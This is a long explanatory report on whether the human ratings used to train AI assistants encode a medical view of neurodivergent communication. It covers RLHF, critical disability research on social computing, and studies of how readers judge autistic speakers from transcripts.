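# Do the human ratings that train AI assistants carry a medical view of atypical expression?

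## What is the claim, and how do ratings train an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Their developers train them in stages, and in one stage people (or, increasingly, other models) judge which of several answers to a request is best. Some researchers argue that these judgements teach the assistant a narrow standard of good communication that suits most people, but under which the habits of many autistic people, people with ADHD and others count as faults.

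A pair of answers in Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows where such a standard could enter. Both reply to an imagined user who has to give a presentation the next day and is panicking. The first, at 24 words, opens with "You'll be fine", tells the user to practise the slides a few times and get some sleep, and adds "stop overthinking it". The second, at 48 words, calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a quick practice run "if you can", and advises the user to pick one or two main points and then rest. Lambert labels the first style "blunt, low-empathy" and the second "warmer, more supportive".

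Most people rating the two answers would probably prefer the second. Part of the case for it is unrelated to tone, since choosing one or two points is better advice than anything in the shorter answer. But some panicking readers want only the instructions, and for them the sympathy is a distraction. Lambert uses the pair to explain style and makes no point about disability. Still, "low-empathy" describes an attitude, and the only evidence for that attitude is 24 words of text.

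Autistic participants in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), an interview study of AI advice, liked answers that were concise, unambiguous and warm in tone. Neither of Lambert's answers quite combines these qualities, so it would be a mistake to assume that neurodivergent readers want the blunt one and everyone else wants the warm one.

### From ratings to an assistant

Developers use ratings fairly late in training. They first train a model on a huge quantity of text, after which it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Developers next show the model many examples of requests with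 good answers, until it replies in that form. Training from ratings follows, in three stages.

First, the developer asks raters to read a request and two or more answers and mark which answer is better. The scale often has five points, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie. Lambert notes that developers have often then discarded the strength of the preference and kept only which answer won.

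The developer then builds a reward model, usually by retraining a copy of the language model on the comparisons. The reward model learns to give any answer a single score, which is higher for the kind of answer that raters chose. A standard formula converts wins and losses in the comparisons into scores. From then on, the developer uses the reward model in place of the raters, because it can score answers that no person has read.

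The last stage is preference tuning. The assistant writes several answers to each of many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the rated pairs, but the ratings still determine which kinds of answers become more likely.

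In Lambert's account, training on examples teaches a model the form of an answer, while preference tuning is largely about style and preferences too subtle to write down as rules. A preference for softened speech is the kind of thing this tuning would pick up, which explains why critics look there for a norm about communication. But the norm could also come from the large amount of human writing the model was trained on before raters saw any of its answers.

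### Rubrics and AI judges

People still compare answers, but developers now use AI models for some of the comparisons because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human judgement at a dollar or more as of 2026, and the cost of an AI model's judgement at less than a cent.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese company's model, reports that the company's developers dropped the conventional reward model for tasks where no simple program can check the answer. They assembled training data with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer, and had the model itself judge the answers. They report that this needed only a minimal set of human annotations. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses a "constitution", a long statement of the values the company intends it to have, to produce training data that includes rankings of possible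 responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents checklists as an alternative to training on preferences.

AI judges and rubrics are often used together. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), an AI judge typically applies unstated criteria, while a rubric makes them explicit. Explicit criteria can still reflect a particular taste. One rubric that Lambert reprints, for a request about a museum exhibit, requires exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count. It also calls for "informative and engaging language" and no unnecessary detail, so the judge has to decide what is engaging and how much detail is too much.

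Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human ratings as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data has a lot of noise and little bias, and AI data the opposite. If he is right, an AI judge that has learned a majority taste would apply it more consistently than human raters would. The claim about ratings therefore has to cover judgements by models too, where the norm could come from whoever wrote the rubric or from the judge's earlier training.

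### The disability terms

Neurodivergent people think, sense or communicate in ways that differ from what their society treats as standard. Autistic people, people with ADHD and people with dyslexia are the usual examples. Everyone else is called neurotypical, and neither term is a diagnosis.

Suppose an employee emails a colleague, "This figure is wrong. Send the correct one," and the colleague takes offence. In the medical model, disability is a deficit in the person, to be treated or corrected. The email is then a symptom, and the remedy is to train the employee in social skills. In the social model, disability arises largely from a mismatch between a person and surroundings built for others. Here, the surroundings are an office where people read a bare correction as hostile, and the colleague could learn to read such emails differently just as the employee could learn to write them differently.

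The neurodiversity view holds that neurodivergent traits are human variation and not in themselves defects. Someone who takes this view can still want help with particular difficulties. Masking means hiding those traits to pass as neurotypical, as the employee might by adding "Hope you're well!" and "I was just wondering" to every message.

The email is a mild example of atypical expression, which is communication that departs from majority convention, for example by being very direct, literal, detailed or unsoftened. Taking a medical view of it means treating the departure as a fault in the writer. A rater could do that without thinking about medicine, by giving the plain version a lower rating for sounding cold.

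### The claim as a chain

Put together, the claim has five links.

1. People share a norm about expression and think less of those who depart from it.
2. Raters apply the norm to text, where they have no voice or face to go on.
3. The developer's instructions and choice of raters let it through. Nothing tells raters to set the norm aside, and too few neurodivergent raters take part to offset it.
4. The reward model generalises it, scoring answers to requests and users that no rater had in mind.
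5. The assistant acts on it, in its own style or in what it does with other people's.

All five links must hold for ratings to have given an assistant the norm. If one is missing, the assistant could still show the norm, but it would have got it some other way.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the training method that may fail: that people have preferences about model outputs, that rating tasks elicit those preferences, and that reward models can learn from the result. The paper argues that a rater's response often expresses no genuine preference. Careless clicking would make any norm harder to learn from the ratings, including a medical view of atypical expression. But the paper also points out that reward models learn to predict the majority's choice and that developers filter out or give less weight to items on which raters disagree, so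 a convention that most raters share has a good chance of surviving training.

A rater who picks the warmer reply to the panicking presenter has expressed a taste. The rater takes a medical view only if they treat the plainer style as something wrong with whoever uses it, and a choice between two answers does not record that. Evidence that ratings favour warmth is easier to find than evidence that they carry a medical view, but it does not show that they carry one.

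Raters also usually judge an assistant's answers, not a disabled person's speech, and someone can want a gentle assistant without minding a blunt colleague. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the responses people prefer from an AI from the responses they would give themselves. They show that training on preferences can make a model's behaviour less human-like, even when both the preferences and the responses come entirely from people. This is a reason not to infer how people view human speech from what they prefer in AI answers, although the paper did not study how people judge one another.

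Ratings can affect how an assistant treats disabled people only if the assistant also applies the learned preference to text that somebody else wrote. It might do so when a user asks it to improve an email, assess a job application or say whether a message was rude. This is plausible because a reward model scores text by its features, and an email can be "unsoftened" just as an answer can. But it is an inference that needs testing on finished assistants.

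### Who has made the claim

In *Unheard and Misunderstood*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mockaitytė (2025) follows the argument through all three stages of training, using adults with ADHD as the case. Mockaitytė read published accounts of the methods of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek and asked what might go wrong at each stage. The thesis is a literature review with no measurements of its own, and Mockaitytė says its links are interpretive and "should not be treated as a direct empirical finding".

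Its central idea, hermeneutical injustice, comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. People suffer this injustice when their society lacks the concepts to make sense of an important part of their experience, because people like them have had little part in forming those concepts. Fricker's example is a gay boy in 1950s America, who can find himself described only as sick, sinful or going through a stage. Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi's *Can Simple Prompt Modifications Make LLMs More Just?*, another Delft project, gives the example of a student with undiagnosed ADHD whom others call lazy. Ralph's thesis, *How Could I Have Known?* (2025), argues that missed diagnoses expose some people with ADHD to this injustice.

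These ADHD cases fit awkwardly with a complaint about the medical model, because the student lacks a medical category. Fricker's idea is broader than that complaint, since a shortage of any kind of concept can cause the harm, and a diagnosis sometimes supplies the missing one. The equivalent for direct speech would be if a rater or an assistant could describe a bare sentence only as "rude" or "low-empathy".

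Mockaitytė finds a risk of this kind at every stage. Small pools of raters may leave out whole ways of communicating. OpenAI used 40 contractors for an early model, and Anthropic about 20 workers, all in the United States. Raters who must choose between two answers cannot reject both. Safety rules in the reward model may penalise words that a marginalised group has reclaimed. In the final stage, the assistant may end up using only a few high-scoring styles, which engineers call mode collapse. The poster for the thesis, Mockaitytė's *How are hermeneutical injustices encoded in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)?*, adds that proportional recruitment would not be enough, because other raters could still outweigh the minority with ADHD. Mockaitytė puts the share of adults with ADHD at 2 to 4%, so a pool of 40 would include one or two.

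Mockaitytė's example for the final stage may get the direction of the effect wrong. She supposes that most people prefer concise answers, so training would remove the wordier style that adults with ADHD tend to use. But Lambert lists a bias towards verbosity among the known faults of preference data, which would make assistants wordier. Neurodivergent users also seem to have met the opposite problem. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) reports that they often find answers geared to neurotypical patterns, by which they mean dense paragraphs and points left for the reader to infer. Mockaitytė also conflates how people write with what they like to read. Her thesis reports that adults with ADHD lose focus faster over time, which is a reason to want short answers even if they write at length themselves.

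Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) make the claim most directly, in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*. They write that developers train models on preference data that "disproportionately reflects neurotypical and ablebodied viewpoints", and that the process penalises departures from neurotypical convention. They give this as background, with citations, and their experiment tests something else. They had language models rewrite Reddit sentences twice, once in the voice of an autistic person and once in a neurotypical voice. Across 13,274 usable pairs from seven models, the neurotypical versions kept slightly more of the original wording, by 0.019 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The two versions did not differ significantly in how well they kept the meaning.

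Rizvi and colleagues attribute the distortion to alignment training, the stage that includes preference tuning. But they tested only finished models and had no copy of the same model from before that stage, so the gap could as easily come from the text the models first learned from, or from trouble with the instruction. They rely on earlier work for the norm itself. One source is a 2024 critical review of research on robots and autism, which they cite for the view that mainstream AI research treats autism as a pathological deficit.

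## What did critical disability theory find in social computing research?

Scholars who use critical disability theory examine the norm a person fails to meet before they examine the person. They ask whose standard of normal a law, classroom or research paper assumes, and whom that standard disadvantages. Several of them have read the research on social computing, the branch of computer science that deals with systems people use to communicate, such as social networks, video calls and multiplayer games. They found that much of the work on neurodivergent users is meant to make them behave more like everyone else.

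This research covers researchers who design and study communication technology, not people who rate AI answers. For those researchers, it bears on the first part of the claim, that people share a norm about expression and think less of those who depart from it. It also gives critics a way to tell a medical view from ordinary taste, which they can't do from a choice between two answers alone.

### Looking for the norm

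The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Disability Theory* describes the theory as a method rather than a subject area. Its users study the social norms that turn certain attributes into impairments, rather than the impairments themselves. If a person speaks in a flat voice, for example, a clinician might look for a cause and a treatment. A critical disability theorist would ask how much a voice has to rise and fall before people call it normal, and what happens to speakers whose voices vary less.

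The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry gives three grounds on which people class a variation as an impairment: statistical (the trait is far from the average), biological (it departs from a theory of how humans function) and normative (it falls short of a view of human flourishing). A very flat voice is statistically unusual, but concluding that something is wrong with the speaker also requires a biological or normative argument, and finding the voice off-putting is neither.

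Traditional disability studies, which grew out of the social model, usually treats impairment as a natural fact and disability as what society adds to it. Many critical theorists reject that division. The philosopher Shelley Tremain argues that impairment is itself socially constructed. One can use critical disability theory without accepting her claim. A flat voice may well have a neurological cause, but it is still fair to ask why the speaker, and not the listener, should have to adjust.

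The double empathy thesis gives a reason to look at the listener. *On the ontological status of autism* (Milton, 2012) responds to psychologists who attribute autistic people's social difficulties to a missing "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Milton points out that non-autistic people are often badly wrong about what autistic people think and feel. When two people with very different outlooks misunderstand each other, both contribute to the failure, so one person's deficit can't fully explain it.

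Milton then explains why people still attribute the breakdown to the autistic person. Non-autistic people find such breakdowns jarring because they rarely experience them, while autistic people experience them all the time. Someone who assumes their own way of interacting is correct can explain the breakdown away by labelling the other person abnormal. Autistic people also have more reason to learn how the other side interacts, because they need to understand the majority to get by. Milton thinks many have gained more insight into non-autistic society than non-autistic people have into theirs. *More on the ontological status of autism and double empathy* (2014), a reply in the same journal, suggests that many autistic people can eventually learn the majority's criteria because those criteria are public.

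Milton's essay is a few pages of theory with no data. *Theory of autistic mind*, a paper on how autistic people communicate, cites later studies in which non-autistic people had trouble inferring autistic people's feelings and thoughts. Experiments on first impressions have more directly tested Milton's thesis that misunderstanding runs both ways. Even if it does, Milton's argument doesn't show that the two groups misunderstand each other equally, though the essay is written as if they do.

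Keyes (2020), in *Automating autism*, analysed 82 papers on using machine learning to diagnose autism, together with the publicity and press coverage of Daivergent, a company that employs autistic people to label data for AI systems. Keyes argues that people accept what someone tells them only if they regard that person as able to know it. A researcher who believes that autistic people understand neither others nor themselves therefore has no reason to ask them anything. Keyes found that the diagnosis papers mostly drew on the views of families. One study called the parents its "participants", although the data concerned autistic people aged up to 17.

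Of this work, the Daivergent material comes closest to the rating of AI answers. Daivergent's founders, who both have autistic relatives, credited autistic workers with a "unique aptitude" for focused, repetitive processes. With one exception, no autistic person spoke in the material Keyes collected, which ran to December 2019. Autistic people were already helping to produce training data, but the company advertised their stamina, whereas developers who collect preference ratings pay for judgement. Keyes also observes that others often treat very direct autistic speech as rude or disruptive, which is the norm at issue here, but does not measure how often.

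None of these writers offers a checklist. Four questions cover most of what they look for in a text:

1. Whom does the author expect to change?
2. Whose comfort counts as success?
3. Whom did the author ask, and at what stage?
4. Does the author describe a difference as a symptom?

A yes to the last question nearly defines the medical model. The other three questions are useful because people can hold a medical view without using medical words, like the colleague who took offence at a plainly worded email.

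### A device that monitors tone of voice

SayWAT is a wearable device that alerts autistic adults when they speak too loudly or with atypical prosody, meaning unusual pitch and intonation. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (Baillargeon, Yoon and Zhang, 2024) discusses a story that SayWAT's designers used to explain the device. Jane, an autistic student, is meeting her new roommate, Lucy. Jane knows she can sound bored and wants Lucy to see how excited she is, so she checks her pitch on the device. After a few alerts she manages to adjust her voice, and Lucy notices and smiles.

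Only Jane changes in this story, and Lucy's smile is the sign that the change worked. Baillargeon and colleagues conclude that Lucy would not like Jane without the device, which is more than the story supports. Jane herself wants to let Lucy know she is excited, so a tool that helps her do that is not obviously an imposition.

But Jane is invented, and the designers had real autistic adults they could ask. SayWAT's designer LouAnne Boyd later wrote *Prefigurative Politics and Passionate Witnessing* with a critic of such devices. According to a11y-paradise's summary of that account, the people who tried SayWAT received constant alerts about their flat voices and chose to ignore them. They wanted help understanding other people's tone. Boyd realised that she had built the device without first asking autistic adults whether they wanted it.

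The language of the original paper fits this history. It noted among its limitations that autistic users might not realise their intonation was unusual, "much less be seeking a solution for it". It treated the lack of demand as a lack of awareness rather than as evidence that there was no problem to solve. That makes sense only if unusual intonation is a fault whether or not the speaker minds it.

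The third question matters most in this case. If autistic adults had asked for alerts about their own voices, the same hardware would have been an aid like any other. Similarly, a description of a device that prompts its wearer to make eye contact would not show whether the wearer wants it for job interviews, or finds eye contact painful and wears it because a parent insists.

Boyd has since accepted much of the criticism. *Counterventions* (Williams, Boyd and Gilbert, 2023) re-examines earlier autism projects and sets out an approach that begins with what a community wants. Baillargeon and colleagues report that Boyd discusses SayWAT's faults in detail in that paper. Even so, the 2024 author guidance for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, gave SayWAT as its only example of social computing research with neurodivergent people.

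The comparison with ratings fails on the first question, because when a rater marks down a blunt answer, only the assistant has to change, unless it applies the same preference to people's own writing.

### The review of 84 papers

SayWAT is only one device, so Baillargeon and colleagues wanted to know how common its assumptions were. They searched the library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large scholarly society, for papers from January 2013 to June 2023 that combined a term such as "autistic", "ADHD" or "dyslexia" with one such as "social media" or "communication". They started in 2013 because researchers had published several calls for a neurodiversity approach between 2010 and 2013, and a decade seemed long enough to see whether the field had responded.

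The search returned 863 results. Screening titles and abstracts removed 488, including papers on purely diagnostic systems and papers that used "ASD" to mean "agile software development". The first author then reviewed the remaining 375 and removed 207, mostly because they had nothing to do with communication or social behaviour. Reading the other 168 in full excluded 84 more: 58 did not let users communicate open-ended feelings or wishes, 15 involved no users or other stakeholders, and 11 were confined to therapy. The final set had 84 papers.

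The authors left out therapy and skills training because they were interested in systems meant for ordinary social life. One would expect the aim of correcting behaviour to be most explicit in the areas they excluded. The 84 papers are therefore a fairly hard test of the critics' suspicion, and the share with a medical framing is probably lower than in the wider field.

The authors first tried to label each paper as following a medical or a social model, but they could not do this reliably because few researchers state which model they follow. The authors instead coded the motive for each project, choosing the best fit from five descriptions.

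| Motive for the project | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understand neurodivergent people's existing practices | 23 | 27% |
| Improve productivity, for example at work or school | 17 | 20% |
| Reduce symptoms, for example by enforcing eye contact | 16 | 19% |
| Support expression without prescribing it | 15 | 18% |
| Strengthen relationships with family, friends or others | 13 | 15% |

In the productivity and symptom papers, Baillargeon and colleagues found almost exclusively negative descriptions of neurodivergent traits, with technology presented as the remedy. They say many of the relationship papers also described neurodivergent expression as harmful to family and friends. In their abstract, they call the research "largely medicalized".

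Their own table of motives supports a weaker description, and "often medicalised" seems about right. The productivity and symptom papers make up 39% of the papers. Adding all the relationship papers would bring the figure to 55%, but they attribute the problem to many of those, not all. The two motives they consider closest to the social model account for 45%. The productivity category is also debatable, since its codebook examples include limiting distractions at work, which many employees with ADHD would ask for. They found no clear trend in these motives over the decade, so the calls for reform had no visible effect on them.

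The participant figures also need careful reading. The 84 papers contained 181 separate samples of people, of which the authors describe 101 as neurodivergent and 72 as neurotypical. The neurodivergent samples averaged 15.6 people and the neurotypical ones 29.7, so the authors infer that studies consulting both groups had about two neurotypical participants for each neurodivergent one. But the median was eight for both groups, so typical samples were the same size and a few large ones must have pulled up the neurotypical average. There were also more neurodivergent samples. Multiplying the averages by the number of samples gives about 1,580 neurodivergent people and 2,140 neurotypical ones, a ratio closer to four to three, though some samples had no stated size.

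Neurotypical participants appeared in 53 of the 84 papers, usually as parents, teachers or medical experts. Among neurodivergent samples with a stated gender, 80% were mostly male, while 62.5% of the neurotypical samples were mostly female. The relationship researchers studied most was apparently between mothers and sons. Autistic participants appeared in 49 papers, 38 of which included no other neurodivergent group.

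The clearest result is that most papers involved neurodivergent people only in evaluating a system, or not at all. Only 11 papers (13%) involved them throughout, in deciding what a system should do, designing it and evaluating it. In 47 papers (56%) they took part only in the evaluation, and in 17 (20%) they took no direct part. The remaining nine fell in between. By the time of an evaluation, the designers have already decided what the problem is, so it is late for participants to report that nobody wanted alerts, for example, though they can still report that an alert is too loud.

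ProCom, another of Boyd's devices, measures the distance between an autistic child and the person they are talking to, to help the child keep a proper distance. Parents and medical experts advised on the design, and the children became involved at the end. A 12-year-old boy called it "really cool but creepy". An 11-year-old girl suggested disguising it as a decorative belt so that the wearer would not seem to be spying on everybody. The evaluation concentrated on what made parents comfortable, although the children were thinking about how other people would see them.

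Some of the reviewed papers contain evidence against the deficits researchers expected. One team assumed autistic people would be more vulnerable to phishing, but found they were better than neurotypical users at spotting malicious links. Recruitment seems to affect such results a good deal. Studies that recruited through skills-training centres described participants who exposed private details online, whereas studies that recruited on the open internet found neurodivergent users more cautious than others.

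Another paper tested TalkingBoogie, a pair of apps that help children communicate and help the adults around them share observations. One teacher used to discipline a child for making noises. While using the app, the teacher began to look for what the child intended, and realised that the noises were attempts to talk about television programmes. This illustrates double empathy, because the adult had been the one failing to understand, but it is a single anecdote, and many noises mean nothing.

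A few projects adapted their rules to their users. On Autcraft, a Minecraft server with many autistic players, the moderators let one player post messages they would normally treat as spam, because that player needed to use the chat in an unusual way. They kept the rules that protected safety and were flexible about the others.

### Autistic children and wearable devices

Two other reviews cover much of what Baillargeon and colleagues left out. In *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research*, Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues (2019) searched psychology and computing journals for papers on technologies meant for autistic children under ten. They narrowed 2,083 results to 185 papers from 148 projects, keeping those on therapy and skills training.

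They then coded what each technology was for, allowing a paper more than one purpose. Of roughly 200 purposes, 89 were teaching social skills, including recognising emotions, imitating others and holding conversations. Therapy accounted for 31 and well-being for only eight. Only one paper aimed to educate an autistic child's classmates, which is a very uneven division of effort if misunderstanding runs both ways.

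Autistic children had little say in the design of the technologies. Researchers involved outsiders such as teachers, parents or children in designing 21 projects, and ten of those included the children who would use the technology. Boys outnumbered girls nine to one in the studies, compared with about two to one among children diagnosed with autism. Spiel and colleagues conclude that the technologies embody the expectations of a neurotypical society that sees autism as a deficit to be corrected.

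The strongest evidence for this is that adults set nearly all the goals and judged the results, most often by watching the children. The count of purposes does not establish it on its own, because adults teach all children under ten social skills such as taking turns, and few people would call that medical treatment.

Williams and Gilbert (2020), in *Perseverations of the Academy*, surveyed wearable technology for autistic people and also found that it focused mainly on social skills training. Baillargeon and colleagues report that 90% of the technologies in the survey were designed to replace a supposed deficit with normal behaviour, while 10% addressed needs that users had identified, such as regulating their emotions or coping with sensory input. Williams and Gilbert think wearables may be unusually well suited to helping people with regulation and planning, and complain that researchers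 have neglected those uses.

A 90% share is far above anything in the review of 84 papers. The two teams coded different things, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a higher share is what one would expect if the medical view is strongest in products intended to change behaviour. This matters for AI assistants because people use them both to communicate as they like and to correct how they communicate. Asking an assistant to make an email more professional invites that kind of correction, unlike asking it to check the spelling.

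### How far to trust these readings

Two of the authors first coded random batches of ten papers, revising any code on which they agreed less than 80% of the time. The first author then applied the finished codes alone to all 84 papers. Even with 80% agreement, a second coder could have assigned a different motive to up to 17 of the 84, enough to change the share of medical framing substantially. This matters less for the stage of consultation, since authors normally report whether they interviewed users before building something. The finding about who was consulted is therefore more reliable than the finding about attitudes.

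The review also covers only English-language papers from ACM venues, as its authors acknowledge. They excluded only three papers for their language, but searching an American society's library in English had already largely determined which papers they would find. Of the 84 papers, 49 came from North American universities, 25 from European ones and none from Africa. The review by Spiel and colleagues partly makes up for the narrow range of venues, because it includes psychology journals from outside the ACM. Both reviews offer little evidence about places where people have different ideas of what is rude or disordered.

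The reviews are also not independent of one another. Keyes co-wrote the review on autistic children. Baillargeon and colleagues adapted their search terms from an earlier review that Spiel co-wrote, and they cite the wearables survey among their reasons for expecting a medical bias. Because the reviewers share a theory and, in part, colleagues, their three reviews are weaker evidence than three by unconnected researchers would be.

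A sceptic could go further and say that the theory guarantees its own results. Its adherents are open about their commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one who wants knowledge "in support of justice", and Baillargeon and colleagues, at least one of whom is neurodivergent, write that what they read often upset and enraged them. Some academics have objected to such work on those grounds. Examiners of Rua Williams, the first author of the wearables survey, called critical disability perspectives "hostile" and "biased", according to a11y-paradise.

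The usual reply is that the research under criticism also has values but doesn't state them. That is true, since calling a flat voice a problem is a value judgement, but it doesn't show that the critics read any particular paper correctly. Better support for the critics is that their method can reach favourable conclusions, as it roughly did for the 38 papers about existing practices or free expression. Boyd's change of mind is also some evidence in their favour, because Boyd had more reason than most to defend SayWAT. *Prefigurative Politics and Passionate Witnessing* (Williams and Boyd, 2019) describes how critic and designer came to work together.

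Some individual readings are still strained. Keyes quotes a spokesman for the software company Salesforce, who said of workers with intellectual disabilities that "these folks" set up the offices so that "people" could focus on work when they came in. Keyes takes the contrast as a sign that the speaker did not quite see the workers as people, but it is at least as likely that "people" just meant whoever was using the office that day. The quotation also concerns neither Daivergent nor a diagnostic system. Anyone who searches raters' comments for a medical view will be similarly tempted to read too much into their wording, and would do better to start with questions that have checkable answers, such as whom the developer asked.

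Other critics accept that norms can be unfair but think the neurodiversity view neglects people with high support needs. A person who cannot speak, or who needs help with eating and dressing, may gain little from hearing that their condition is a natural variation. Spiel and colleagues take this objection seriously. They criticise advocates who call autism a gift, and note that the people who argue for neurodiversity can already make themselves heard, if with difficulty. They also think the social model has worked better for wheelchair users than for autistic people, because it is easier to specify a ramp than a change in how strangers interpret silence. They still hold the neurodiversity view but accept that the variation can itself be limiting.

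Baillargeon and colleagues likewise say that a purely social model is inadequate for people who need a lot of daily help, and that researchers have to use both the social and medical models where each is appropriate. For example, they accept a medical approach to preventing self-harm but object to using it to make someone fidget less. Help with communication need not involve correction either. Seventeen of the 84 papers they reviewed dealt with systems that let people who do not speak express themselves by other means. In principle, such systems expand what a person can say, but in practice parents often choose the vocabulary, which can limit a child to requests that the parent finds acceptable.

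This answers the objection that the neurodiversity view leaves no room for help, but it doesn't settle who should speak for people with high support needs. Support centres tend to offer researchers their more sociable members, so studies often miss people who speak little or not at all, including many who depend on technology to communicate. Parents know these people well but have interests of their own, and an articulate autistic adult with a university post may share little with them beyond the diagnosis. Rating work that involves reading and comparing long written answers would exclude many of the same people. Even a developer who recruited many neurodivergent raters would therefore hear mostly from those who are comfortable with text.

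## Do people mark down atypical expression when they see only text?

People who rate AI answers can't hear a flat voice or see someone avoid eye contact, the traits that SayWAT and several similar devices target. If people react badly only to voices and faces, raters of text have nothing to react to, and the claim that their ratings carry a medical view of atypical expression is much weaker. Psychologists have tested whether text alone provokes the same reaction by showing some people a video of an autistic speaker and giving others only a transcript.

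### Ten seconds of speech

In *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017) recorded 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults giving a mock audition for a reality or game show. They made five versions of a ten-second clip from each recording: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image and a transcript. Each of 214 undergraduates judged all 40 people in only one version, with no mention of autism. The students scored each person from 0 to 3 on ten items. Six were traits, such as awkwardness, likeability and intelligence, and four were intentions, such as whether the student would start a conversation with the person.

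Across all the versions, autistic people averaged 1.46 and non-autistic people 1.76. The gap was widest for awkwardness, and there was no significant gap for intelligence or trustworthiness. Autistic people were rated lower even from a still image. Their average rose from 1.36 on video with sound to 1.59 in transcripts, where the remaining difference between the groups could easily have been chance. The paper concludes that "style, not substance, drives negative impressions".

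Most of the large literature on first impressions of autistic people concerns people whom the observers could see or hear. *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, for example, lists studies in which observers found autistic adults less likeable, more awkward and less credible, based on images, videos or live contact. This is a serious problem for critics of ratings, because they can't simply apply those results to text.

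But the transcript result doesn't rule out a penalty in text. The gap in transcripts was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29), which most psychologists would call small. With only 20 speakers in each group, a real gap of that size would reach statistical significance only about one time in seven. The readers also had little to judge, because ten seconds of speech is only about 25 words.

Sasson and colleagues also use "style" for how a person looks and sounds. In a written answer, "style" means the wording, including how direct it is, how much detail it gives and whether it opens with sympathy. A transcript keeps the wording, but the first ten seconds of an audition give speakers little chance to be unusually blunt or detailed. A transcript of speech also lacks the features people choose when they write, such as a greeting or a sign-off.

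### Longer transcripts

Studies that gave readers more text have found conflicting results. Maras, Norris and colleagues (2020), in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, put 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults through a seven-question mock job interview. Four employment professionals read the transcripts without knowing which interviewees were autistic, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Autistic interviewees averaged 3.41 and non-autistic interviewees 3.91, a large gap of 1.03 standard deviations. The professionals also rated the autistic interviewees as less confident, less likeable, worse at communicating and harder to work with. Their ratings of competence, knowledge and intelligence did not differ significantly between the groups.

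So people can mark down autistic speakers from text alone. But the professionals also wrote how each answer could be improved, and few of their comments were about bluntness. Only nine in all were about over-literal answers. They most often asked for examples (130 comments on autistic interviewees, 90 on the others), more relevant detail (125 and 60) and more focus on the question (114 and 84). An answer without examples is less useful to an employer, even if it is polite. In the comments closest to a norm about expression, the professionals told interviewees to say fewer negative things about themselves (34 comments on autistic interviewees, 15 on the others). Some autistic interviewees worried afterwards that they had been too honest.

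Maras and colleagues then rewrote the questions. A question about experience of managing high workloads became a request for an example of having many tasks and little time, followed by questions about what the situation was, what the person did and whether it worked. Six months later, 21 people from each group came back and answered the new questions. Both groups did better, and the autistic interviewees improved more. Among those who returned, the gap in answer scores fell from 0.85 to 0.62 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant but not negligible. The professionals still found autistic interviewees less likeable and harder to work with. One weakness of the study is that the groups differed in gender as well as diagnosis, since 15 of the 25 autistic interviewees were men, compared with five of the others.

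A different experiment found the reverse. CDCI's *Seeing is Disliking* (2023), a University of Vermont summary of work by Whelpley and May, describes 15 autistic and 15 neurotypical students who each gave a five-minute speech as if applying for their dream job. The 151 students who watched the videos preferred the neurotypical candidates. The 158 who read transcripts preferred the autistic candidates and thought them more qualified and more straightforward, so directness may have helped.

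Norris, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews*, point out that Whelpley and May told their speakers what to cover and gave them time to prepare. They instead reused interviews recorded by Maras and colleagues, with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic interviewees. Ninety people, most with some interviewing experience, each watched one interview and read another. Video raised the non-autistic interviewees' scores for confidence and communication but did not significantly raise the autistic interviewees' scores. The overall difference between the groups was not significant, but in the transcripts autistic interviewees averaged lower on all nine items. The widest gap was again in how easy the person would be to work with.

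Readers have also judged autistic children more negatively from short transcripts. In *Negative first impression judgements of autistic children by non-autistic adults*, Boucher, Lukacs and colleagues (2023) used clips of 8 to 14 seconds in which 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children talked about their favourite things. The 61 undergraduates who read transcripts rated the autistic children as more awkward, less likeable and less trustworthy than the non-autistic children, and were less willing to spend time with them.

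This result may be compatible with the one for adults, because the two teams tested different things. Boucher and colleagues tested whether the gap would recur with other raters, while Sasson and colleagues tested whether it would recur with other speakers. The 61 students could have agreed with one another because of a few odd transcripts among 15 children, which would reveal little about autistic children in general. The size of the gap is also unclear, because the paper gives a smaller effect size for transcripts (0.10) than for still images (0.13), where it found no difference. The transcripts also included every "umm", false start and mispronunciation, none of which an AI assistant normally produces.

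| Study | What readers saw | Readers | Scores for autistic speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasson and colleagues | Ten seconds of an audition | Undergraduates | No significant difference |
| Boucher and colleagues | 8 to 14 seconds of a child talking | 61 undergraduates | Lower |
| Maras and colleagues | A job interview with seven questions | Four employment professionals | Lower |
| Norris and colleagues | Some of the same job interviews | 90 people, most with interviewing experience | Lower on average, not significant |
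| Whelpley and May, from CDCI | A prepared five-minute speech | 158 students | Higher |

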